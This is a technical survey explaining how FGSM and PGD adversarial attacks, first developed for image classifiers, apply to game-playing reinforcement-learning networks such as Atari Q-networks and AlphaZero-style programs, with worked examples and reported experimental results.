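# Gradient-based attacks on game-playing neural networks: do FGSM and PGD carry over from image classifiers?

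## How gradient attacks work and what a game-playing network computes

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a neural network handles it wrongly. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are the two standard methods for making adversarial examples. Both use the network's gradients, which measure how quickly its error rises or falls as each input value changes. Neural networks also play games, some from the pixels of an Atari screen and some from an encoding of a Go or chess board. Whether FGSM and PGD also work on these networks depends on what the attacks require and on what the networks take as input and produce as output.

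### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the network assign that label to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation routine. For every network and every image they tried, the routine found a hard-to-see change that caused a misclassification, including a batch of photographs that were all labelled "ostrich" after being altered.

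Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and an attacker can use the gradient to find a harmful direction.

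### From a linear model to FGSM

A much cheaper attack followed a year later, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out what the best small change would be if the network were linear. Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, $g(x) = w \cdot x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the output by

$$w \cdot \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i .$$

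Suppose the attacker may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The terms of the sum do not interact, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time: raise an input by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive, lower it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative. Every term then contributes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, which gives

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n ,$$

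where $m$ is the mean absolute weight. Nothing else within the limit does better. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, while the total effect grows in proportion to their number.

A typical Atari network takes four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, each input shifts the output by only 0.00001 on average, but together they shift it by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.28. If $g$ is the gap between the scores of two actions, that is enough to reverse the choice whenever the gap is smaller than 0.28. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that converting the frames back to 8 bits erases a perturbation of 0.001. An attacker using changes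 this small has to alter the numbers that enter the network, since an ordinary screen could not display the difference.

If the same 28,224 inputs had each moved up or down by 0.001 at random, most of their contributions would have cancelled. For weights of equal size $m$, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.0017 here. That is 168 times smaller than the shift when all the contributions have the same sign.

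A deep network is not linear, but near any given input a linear function approximates it. Classifiers come with a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the output of a network with weights $\theta$ disagrees with the correct label $y$. Putting the gradient of that loss in the place of $w$ gives FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

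Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes all of $\nabla_x J$ in one pass. In the Atari example, $w$ is the slope of the whole network with respect to its input. No single unit has 28,224 weights; in the network described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a first-layer unit connects only to an 8 × 8 patch of the four frames. The formula also requires a correct label $y$, which a game frame doesn't have, so an attack on a game-playing network needs a substitute.

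FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white. At the same budget, a deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

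It is less certain that linearity explains these failures. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in the same region, and found that they did not. The FGSM direction also crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. This is strong evidence against the strict version of the linear account. It is weaker evidence against the attack, which works as long as the loss is higher at the end of the step, though the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss that far away.

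### PGD: many small steps

PGD deals with that weakness by taking the gradient again after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. (The word "descent" fits because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) When the limit is $\varepsilon$ per input, projection is simple clipping. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, pixel values could move by at most 8 and each step moved them by 2. Seven steps in one direction would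 carry a pixel 14 away from its original value; the projection holds it at 8. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image is just FGSM.

PGD is usually stronger than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after each step, while FGSM takes a single step in one direction. An attacker can also start PGD from several random points within the allowed set and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from two image datasets and doesn't include games.

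On a CIFAR10 network trained to resist attack, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. PGD's advantage over FGSM shrinks when $\varepsilon$ is small, since the loss is then often close to linear across the whole allowed set and the two methods produce nearly the same altered input. PGD also needs a new gradient for each step, so twenty steps take about twenty times as much computation as FGSM. Huang and colleagues used FGSM in their game experiments because it needs little computation, accepting that a more intensive attack might succeed more often.

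### Measuring the size of a change

One way to limit an attacker is to let each input change by at most $\varepsilon$. Any such limit needs a norm, which measures the size of a whole perturbation as one number. Three norms are common. Huang and colleagues match their budgets across norms by calculating the size, under each one, of a perturbation that changes all $d$ inputs by exactly $\varepsilon$. The fourth column gives these sizes for the Atari input at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

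| Norm | Size of a perturbation | Matched budget | Atari input | Best change in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ($L_\infty$) | Largest change to any one input | $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 | Move every input by $\varepsilon$, in the direction of the gradient's sign |
| $L_2$ | Square root of the sum of squared changes | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 0.168 | Move each input in proportion to its gradient |
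| $L_1$ | Sum of the absolute changes | $\varepsilon d$ | 28.2 | Push the inputs with the steepest gradients to their extremes until the budget runs out |

An $L_1$ budget of 28.2 lets the attacker turn 28 input values from black to white and leave the other 28,196 unchanged, which a person may well notice. The matching also favors the $L_1$ attacker, because every perturbation within the maximum-norm budget is also within the $L_2$ budget, and every perturbation within the $L_2$ budget is also within the $L_1$ budget. Two attacks with the same quoted $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow quite different perturbations.

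### Q-networks, policy networks and value networks

The network of Mnih and colleagues is a Q-network. For each available action, it estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with distant rewards counting for less. Their program converts the Atari screen to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. It then stacks the last four frames because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the stack contains information about movement. The network has one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. Training aims for a high return, which is the total reward an agent collects in one episode of a game.

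The design has changed little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a Q-network with more filters but the same stack of four frames, with values scaled to between 0 and 1. To an attacker, it looks much like an image classifier because it takes in pixels and outputs a short list of scores, and the highest score determines the choice. But the scores mean something different, and one bad choice may have no effect or may make the agent lose the game.

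A policy network outputs a probability for each possible action, which makes it even more like a classifier. Huang and colleagues attacked Q-networks and policies trained with two algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), and used the same layers for all of them.

A value network, or evaluator, returns a single number, the expected result from the current position. An attack on it aims to push that number up or down. This changes play only if another part of the program uses the number to choose moves, as happens in the strongest board-game programs.

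### Joining a network to tree search

AlphaZero is the model for most of those programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe one network that does both jobs,

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $s$ is the position, $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move and $v$ estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. For chess, $\mathbf{p}$ covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero.

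The position enters as input planes, a stack of board-sized grids. In chess, each type of piece has its own grid for each side, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. The stack includes the last eight positions, plus a few grids for information such as castling rights and the move count. Chess takes 119 planes (7,616 numbers) and Go takes 17 (6,137 numbers). These inputs are fewer than Atari's but of the same order, so there are enough of them for the linear argument to apply. However, nearly all of them can only be 0 or 1 on a real board, which is why Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, hold that gradient attacks do not apply directly.

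AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which looks ahead through possible moves and replies in a long series of simulations. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) divides a simulation into three phases:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, preferring those with a high average value so far, a high probability in $\mathbf{p}$ and few earlier visits.
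2. Expansion: on reaching a position at the edge of the tree, it runs the network there once, which yields move probabilities for later simulations and a value $v$.
3. Backpropagation: it carries $v$ back along the path and updates the average value of each move on the way. (Despite the name, this involves no gradients.)

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, AlphaZero used 800 simulations for each search.

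Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B only 0.1. The early simulations go mostly to A. If they turn up a strong reply for the opponent, A's average value drops and later simulations shift to B, which may finish with more visits. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes search in just these terms, as a check on the network's first impression. Training then closes the loop. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights to minimise

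$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

which pulls $v$ towards the actual result $z$ of the game and $\mathbf{p}$ towards the shares of visits $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ that the search produced; the last term keeps the weights small.

An attacker can therefore target the network alone or the whole program, including its search. Lan and colleagues rightly report the two separately, because a perturbation that changes the network's top-ranked move may not change the move the program plays.

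### What the attacker knows, and two meanings of "transfer"

FGSM and PGD need gradients, so they require access to the target's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms for attackers with and without this access, white-box and black-box. A black-box attacker can still submit inputs to the target and learn from its outputs, or can craft inputs on a surrogate, a network whose gradients are available, in the hope that they will also fool the target.

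The surrogate can be easy to obtain. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers saw only the labels that a remote image classifier assigned to inputs of their choice. They trained a substitute on those labels and used it to craft adversarial inputs, 84.24% of which the remote classifier misclassified. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the approach to other kinds of model, such as decision trees, and used 800 queries to build an attack on a classifier hosted by Google, which misclassified 88.94% of the adversarial inputs. In a game, the natural surrogate is another network trained to play it. Huang and colleagues tested surrogates trained with the same algorithm as the target but from a different random start, and surrogates trained with a different algorithm.

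People use "transfer" for both adversarial inputs and attack methods. Here, an adversarial input transfers if it was made on one network and also fools another, while an attack method carries over if it was designed for classifiers and also works on game-playing networks.

An attack method can work on a network that isn't fooled by adversarial inputs made on another, and the reverse can also happen. Szegedy and colleagues' optimisation routine drove every digit classifier they attacked to 100% error, but inputs made on one of those networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, fooled a classifier of a different design only 2% of the time. Zou and colleagues found nearly the reverse with image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most game-playing networks. PGD largely stopped working on these classifiers. Their accuracy under attack on CIFAR10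 was 56%, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training. Adversarial images made on the ordinary networks still fooled them.

A successful white-box attack on an Atari network is evidence that gradient attacks carry over from image classifiers to game-playing networks, but it doesn't show whether the same adversarial inputs transfer between networks. A Go position that misleads two different programs is evidence of transfer, even if whoever found it didn't use gradients.

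## Choosing what to maximise when no move is labelled correct

FGSM and PGD need a correct label, which games don't provide. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, points out that a game-playing network learns by maximising reward, without labels for right and wrong actions. An attacker can choose among several substitutes for the label, which lead to different mistakes.

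### Moving the network away from its own choice

The simplest substitute is the network's own answer. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy already plays well, so they treat its most probable action on the unaltered input $x$, written $a^*$, as the correct one. The attack then looks for an altered input $x'$ that raises the cross-entropy

$$J(x') = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x'),$$

where $\pi(a \mid x')$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$. Attackers use the same device on image classifiers when they don't know the true label. It has an obvious weakness in a game: if the network's first choice was a blunder, pushing it towards another move may improve its play.

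Suppose a policy network gives its three available moves raw scores, or logits, of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so the probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

The loss starts at $-\log 0.55$, or 0.60. Its slope with respect to each logit is that move's probability, except that 1 is subtracted for the top move, which gives −0.45, +0.33 and +0.12. The attack therefore lowers the first logit and raises the other two, giving the second nearly three times the weight of the third. Since the second logit is only 0.5 below the first, the network will most likely switch to the second move. If the expected results of the three moves are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, this switch leaves the player's expected result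 unchanged.

This loss needs probabilities, which a Q-network doesn't produce. Always taking the action with the highest Q-value amounts to a probability of 1 for that action and 0 for all the others. A tiny change to the input almost never alters which action comes out on top, so the loss stays at $-\log 1 = 0$ and its gradient is zero for almost every input. FGSM then has no direction to follow. Huang and colleagues solve this by passing the Q-values through a softmax,

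$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)/T}},$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 1. They do this only while computing the perturbation, and the agent goes on taking the action with the highest Q-value. The temperature has to be high enough for the size of the Q-values, because the softmax approaches the hard choice as $T$ falls and the gradient fades away again.

Another option is to work with the Q-values directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, use the margin

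$$\max_{a \neq a^*} Q(x', a) - Q(x', a^*),$$

which is positive exactly when some other action has overtaken the original choice. Their purpose is defensive (they train Q-networks to keep this margin negative), but an attacker can maximise the same quantity with PGD. In the three-move example, with the logits standing in for Q-values, it lowers the first and raises the second, ignoring the third completely.

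### Moving the whole distribution

An attacker can also try to make the network's probabilities as different as possible from what they were, without singling out any action. Zhang and colleagues call this the maximal action difference attack. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$J(x') = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

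Plain FGSM cannot use this loss because the gradient is zero at the unaltered input. The divergence is never negative and equals zero when $x' = x$, so that point is a minimum. PGD works if it starts from a random point nearby, and Zhang and colleagues add random noise to their gradient steps for the same reason.

They justify the attack with a theorem. The value that the strongest attacker can take away from a policy, in any state, is at most

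$$\alpha \cdot \max_{x,\,x'} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x), \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, another measure of difference, which runs from 0 to 1. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for distant rewards. This is a better argument for the defender than for the attacker. It guarantees that a policy whose probabilities barely change will lose little, but it doesn't say that a large change is costly. The bound is also loose. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the theorem is uninformative once the distance exceeds about 0.01.

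### Moving the network towards a bad action

To do reliable harm, an attacker needs some idea of which actions are bad, and Q-values provide one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, define the worst action $a_w$ as the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state. They then minimise

$$J(x') = -\log \pi(a_w \mid x'),$$

which raises the probability of that action. Their objection to the loss of Huang and colleagues is that making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. The three-move example bears this out, since most of the probability that the first move loses can go to the second.

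Pattanaik and colleagues compared their attack with the FGSM attack on cart-pole and mountain car, small control tasks with only a few input numbers, and theirs reduced the agents' rewards more. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because their attack also tries several random step lengths along the gradient and keeps the one whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value. Even random noise selected this way, without a gradient, did more damage than the FGSM attack, so much of the advantage may come from checking the candidates.

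The attacker may also be unable to make the network choose the worst action. Suppose the budget lets the attacker shift each logit by at most 0.4. The first move can then fall to 1.6 and the second can rise to 1.9, but the third can't get above 0.9. An attack aimed at the third move may achieve nothing, although one aimed at the second could have succeeded. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) computes upper and lower bounds on every action's Q-value under any allowed perturbation, then takes the lowest-valued action among those that could rank first.

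Wang's starting point is a loss that takes every action into account. The attacker minimises the expected Q-value of whatever the network will do when it receives the altered input:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_a \pi(a \mid x')\, Q(x, a).$$

The probabilities depend on the altered input $x'$, but the Q-values are those of the real state $x$, because the perturbation changes the network's input, not the game. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack by Pattanaik and colleagues got this wrong for agents with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The attack followed the gradient of $Q(x', \pi(x'))$, where $\pi(x')$ is the action chosen. Part of this gradient only lowers the estimated value of $x'$, without making the action worse in the real state. The corrected version, which uses $Q(x, \pi(x'))$, was more successful.

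An attacker who has the policy network may not have any Q-values. Wang shows how to do without them when the policy satisfies $\pi(a \mid x) \propto e^{Q(x,a)/\mu}$ for some positive $\mu$. Taking logarithms gives $Q(x,a) = \mu \log \pi(a \mid x)$ plus a constant, so minimising the expected Q-value is the same as maximising

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid x') \log \pi(a \mid x).$$

Wang argues that optimal policies have this property. This assumption is natural for policies whose training rewards some randomness, but a policy that only maximises reward may split its probability between two equally good moves in any proportion. In the three-move example, the first two moves are equally good but have different probabilities, so the assumption fails and the formula wrongly ranks the second move below the first.

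The table shows which way each loss initially pushes the three logits. A positive number means the attacker gains by raising that logit. Backpropagation multiplies each number by the gradient of its logit with respect to the input, then sums the results to get the input gradient.

| What the attacker does | First move (0.6) | Second move (0.6) | Third move (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the probability of the top move | −0.45 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
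| Raises the margin of the runner-up | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Maximises the KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the probability of the worst move | −0.55 | −0.33 | +0.88 |
| Lowers the expected Q-value | −0.09 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Uses Wang's formula without Q-values | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.14 |

Only the worst-move and expected-value losses push down both good moves. FGSM uses only the sign of each input's gradient, so the overall size of the numbers in a row doesn't affect it, but their proportions do.

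### Aiming at a chosen action

Each of these losses applies to one decision at a time. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) prove that four common types (lowering the best action, raising the worst, minimising expected Q-value and maximising the difference) can each miss the strongest attack. A simplified version of their argument uses a game with two decisions. At the first, going right ends the game with a reward of 4, and going left leads to the second decision, where the good action earns 10 and the bad one earns 0. Without an attack, the agent goes left and earns 10. All four losses push it right at the first decision, because right is the only alternative and has the lower Q-value, but the agent still earns 4. An attacker who lets the agent go left and then makes it choose the bad action can reduce its reward to 0.

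An attacker with a plan like this needs to steer the network towards a chosen action $\hat{a}$. For an agent that always takes its most probable action, Sun and colleagues maximise

$$\pi(\hat{a} \mid x') - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid x'),$$

and the attack succeeds if the result is positive. They train a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose $\hat{a}$ at every step, with the victim's losses as its reward, and use FGSM to find the perturbation. On every Atari agent they tested, this lowered the average return further than any of the single-step losses did. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a related method in which the attacker first constructs a deceptive policy and then perturbs the input to bring the victim's action probabilities close to it.

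The formula is the same as in a targeted attack on a classifier, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The hard part in a game is choosing which action to target, which requires knowledge of the game as well as the network.

### Four measures of success

Researchers report the success of these attacks in several ways, which are easy to confuse:

- The action changed: the network's top choice on $x'$ differs from its top choice on $x$.
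- The value estimate changed: $v(x')$ differs from $v(x)$ by more than some threshold.
- Return was lost: the agent collects less reward over whole episodes under attack than it does without one.
- The game was lost: the agent loses a game that it would otherwise have won or drawn.

If a classifier's original answer was right, any change to that answer is an error. In a game, there is no reason to assume in advance that a different action is a worse one, as Korkmaz (2022) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. Korkmaz therefore counts a direction of change as harmful only if it greatly reduces the agent's expected return while random changes of the same size leave the return about the same. The second condition rules out cases where any noise would disrupt the agent, which is a more ordinary kind of fragility.

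A player on course to win a board game might make 60 moves. One attack changes 40 of them, each time replacing the first move of the example with the equally good second one. Its success rate by the first measure is 67%, but the player's expected result doesn't change. Another attack changes only one move, a success rate of under 2%, but replaces it with the third move of the example. The expected result drops from 0.6 to −0.8, so in a game without draws the chance of winning falls from 80% to 10%. Comparing the attacks by how many actions they change would therefore rank the harmless one above the harmful one.

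*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* provides a simple way to tell such moments apart. It weights each state by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which is small where the choice hardly matters. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, measures the cost of a particular change as

$$Q(x, a^*) - Q(x, a'),$$

where $a'$ is the network's top choice on the altered input. This is zero when the two actions are equally good, however much the probabilities have moved. Such figures are only as reliable as the Q-values behind them, and they assume that the agent plays normally afterwards. An attacker who interferes at every step breaks that assumption. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how perturbations compound over a sequence of decisions, which doesn't happen when a classifier labels separate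 pictures. A poor move may take the agent into a situation it handles badly, or it may have time to recover, and only playing on will settle which.

An attack can also lower an agent's return without making it lose. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the return is the difference between the scores, so an agent whose return falls from 21 to 5 still wins. In Go and chess the usual reward is the final result, so a lower average return means worse results. But the position still limits what an attack can do. In their attacks on Go programs, Lan and colleagues skip positions in which the side to move is already losing, because there is no correct move to lead the program away from. They also require the new move to be clearly worse according to a stronger program, since a position may have several best moves.

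### Attacks on a value network

A value network seems easier to attack, because the attacker needs no label or softmax. FGSM becomes

$$x' = x \pm \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x v(x)\big),$$

with a plus to raise the estimate and a minus to lower it. The attacker does have to choose a direction. Maximising the squared change $(v(x') - v(x))^2$ runs into the same problem as the KL divergence, a gradient of zero at the starting point.

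Agents trained with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use the value network only during training. Zhang and colleagues tried to disrupt PPO agents by finding inputs with a low value estimate, though their agents controlled simulated robots rather than playing games. The attack did essentially no harm to two of the robots, whose average returns went from 4,620 to 4,589 and from 5,271 to 5,495. The return of a third fell from 3,168 to 1,799. An attack based on a Q-function, which rates the actions themselves, reduced the three returns to 914, 1,036 and 779. Zhang and colleagues explain that $v(x')$ estimates how good the imaginary state is, but the attacker needs to know how good the resulting action is in the real state.

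Board-game programs use value estimates to compare moves. Suppose a program evaluates the position after each of three possible moves and plays the move with the highest value. If an attack lowers all the estimates by 0.2, from 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8 to 0.4, 0.4 and −1.0, every estimate is wrong but their order is the same. To make the program play the third move, the attacker has to raise that move's value by more than 1.4 relative to both others, on a scale only 2 wide.

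With a linear evaluator, FGSM can produce the largest possible error in every value estimate without affecting play. If $v(x) = w \cdot x$ and the attacker adds the same perturbation $\delta$ to the input for every position, each estimate shifts by $w \cdot \delta$, so the order of the moves stays the same for any $\delta$.

Real value networks aren't linear, so a perturbation can affect one position more than another. An attacker who wants to promote a bad move $c$ over a good move $a$ should therefore maximise the difference

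$$J(\delta) = v(x_c + \delta) - v(x_a + \delta),$$

where $x_c$ and $x_a$ are the inputs for the positions after the two moves and both values are from the point of view of the player choosing between them. The gradient at the start is $\nabla v(x_c) - \nabla v(x_a)$. Since the two positions differ by only one move, their gradients may be similar and largely cancel, leaving the attacker much less to work with than an attack on a single estimate would have. If the perturbation reaches only one of the evaluations, there is no cancellation, but then the attacker must be able to alter the inputs separately while the program is comparing its moves.

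## Measured damage to policies that read the screen

The conditions for using FGSM and PGD against Atari agents are almost the same as against image classifiers. In the experiments below, the attacker alters the frames that a trained network receives, but not the game itself. Most studies measure the damage as lost return.

### The first tests

In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with TRPO, A3C and DQN, the Q-network method of Mnih and colleagues. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starts and kept up to three whose scores were close to the best. Strong policies matter because the attack treats the network's top-ranked action as the correct one. Each result is an average over ten episodes.

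In many cases, FGSM with a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more, and no game or training algorithm gave full protection. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to maximum-norm attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison between algorithms is less certain than the main finding, because some combinations of game and algorithm had only one policy good enough to test.

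At equal ε, the $L_1$ attack did the most damage, partly because the matched budgets favour it. But the attack also works differently. In one Pong example, a DQN agent was about to return the ball when the attack used its whole budget on a few pixels, forming a fake second ball below the real one. The agent chose a different action, missed the real ball and lost the point. A ball covers only a few pixels at this resolution, so even a small $L_1$ budget is enough to draw one.

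A person would notice the second ball and might not know which one to follow. The maximum-norm attack also made the agent miss the ball in Pong, but the altered frame looks the same as the original. Only the failure under the maximum-norm attack closely resembles the classic result on image classifiers.

### Random noise as a comparison

An agent that fails under a small adversarial perturbation might also fail under random noise of the same size. Kos and Song (2017) tested this in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, using an A3C agent playing Pong. They added a random amount between 0 and β to every pixel. The agent played about as well as before with β up to 0.02, but much worse with β at 0.05 or above. FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, and they ran most of their attacks with ε = 0.001.

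The paper describes FGSM as orders of magnitude more effective than noise. This slightly overstates the difference, because noise between 0 and 0.05 changes a pixel by 0.025 on average, which is 25 times the FGSM change. The noise also only brightens the picture, so it doesn't quite match the random up-and-down change assumed in the linear argument. Still, a factor of 25 is far too large for general fragility to explain. The agent's frames were 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers per frame, which is a sixteenth of the usual Atari input. By the linear argument, fewer inputs should make an attack weaker.

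Kos and Song also found that the attacker doesn't need a new gradient for every frame. They computed a perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which was as effective as computing a new one for each frame, presumably because successive frames of Pong look alike. When they perturbed only every tenth frame and left the others clean, the attack had little effect.

### Attacking at the right moment

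Perturbing one frame in ten can work, however, if the attacker picks the frames well. Kos and Song attacked only when the agent's value estimate for the unaltered frame was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This rule altered an average of 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which altered 125.

The structure of Pong explains why so few frames can be enough. If 125 frames are a tenth of an episode, the episode lasts about 1,250 frames. An agent that wins 21–0 plays 21 rallies, so each takes about 60 frames. Suppose that a wrong move loses the point only in the last five frames before the ball reaches the paddle. These make up 105 frames, or 8% of the episode. An attack that changes the action in just those frames can turn a 21–0 win into a 21–0 defeat. Another attack might change the action in all the other frames without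 losing the agent a point, provided that the paddle has time to get back into place.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show a real instance. In one game of Pong, they perturbed frame 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, and the reward was unaffected. At frame 84, with the ball close, a perturbation switched the agent's action from up to down and it missed. To find such moments automatically, they measured how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst,

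$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s),$$

and attacked only when this gap reached a threshold. For DQN agents they turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, as Huang and colleagues did. Across five games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. They made the perturbations with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, in this case the agent's least preferred action. Their result is evidence about timing, and says little about FGSM or PGD in particular.

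The two timing rules can disagree. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent is certain to score whatever it does. The value estimate is then high, so Kos and Song's rule triggers an attack, but the perturbation is wasted. The gap in Q-values would be small at that moment. The gap in a policy network's probabilities is less reliable, since a policy can strongly favour one of several equivalent actions. Kos and Song checked all six of Pong's actions and found only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), so an attack can change the agent's action without changing how the paddle moves.

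An attacker can also learn when to attack. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second Q-network that decides only whether to attack at each step. They list three attacks on a Pong agent. The agent's return was −9.4 when 56% of frames were perturbed, −8.7 at 15% and −11.4 at 4%, so the attack that perturbed the fewest frames did the most harm.

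How well an attack works when it targets only some steps depends on the game. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked ordinary DQN agents in Pong and Freeway by replacing frames with generated ones, where FGSM would add noise. To attack only some of the steps, they picked those with the widest gap between the best and worst Q-values. In Pong, attacking a quarter of the steps was nearly as damaging as attacking all of them, with returns of −20.8 and −21.0. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing, so a single wrong step loses only a little time, which the agent can make up. The agent's return there was 34.1 without an attack, 19.6 with a quarter of the steps attacked, and 1.2 with all of them attacked.

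DreamerV3, a newer type of agent that learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model, shows the same weak relationship between changed actions and lost return. *WMAttack* (2026) searched for the best attack on DreamerV3 in each of a range of Atari games, and mostly selected automatic variants of PGD. In Breakout, the best attack changed 48% of the agent's actions and removed 88% of its return. In Alien, it changed 68% of the actions and removed 67% of the return. In Freeway, an attack that changed 52% of the actions removed none of the return, but the result would be the same if the agent had never learned to cross the road and so had no return to lose.

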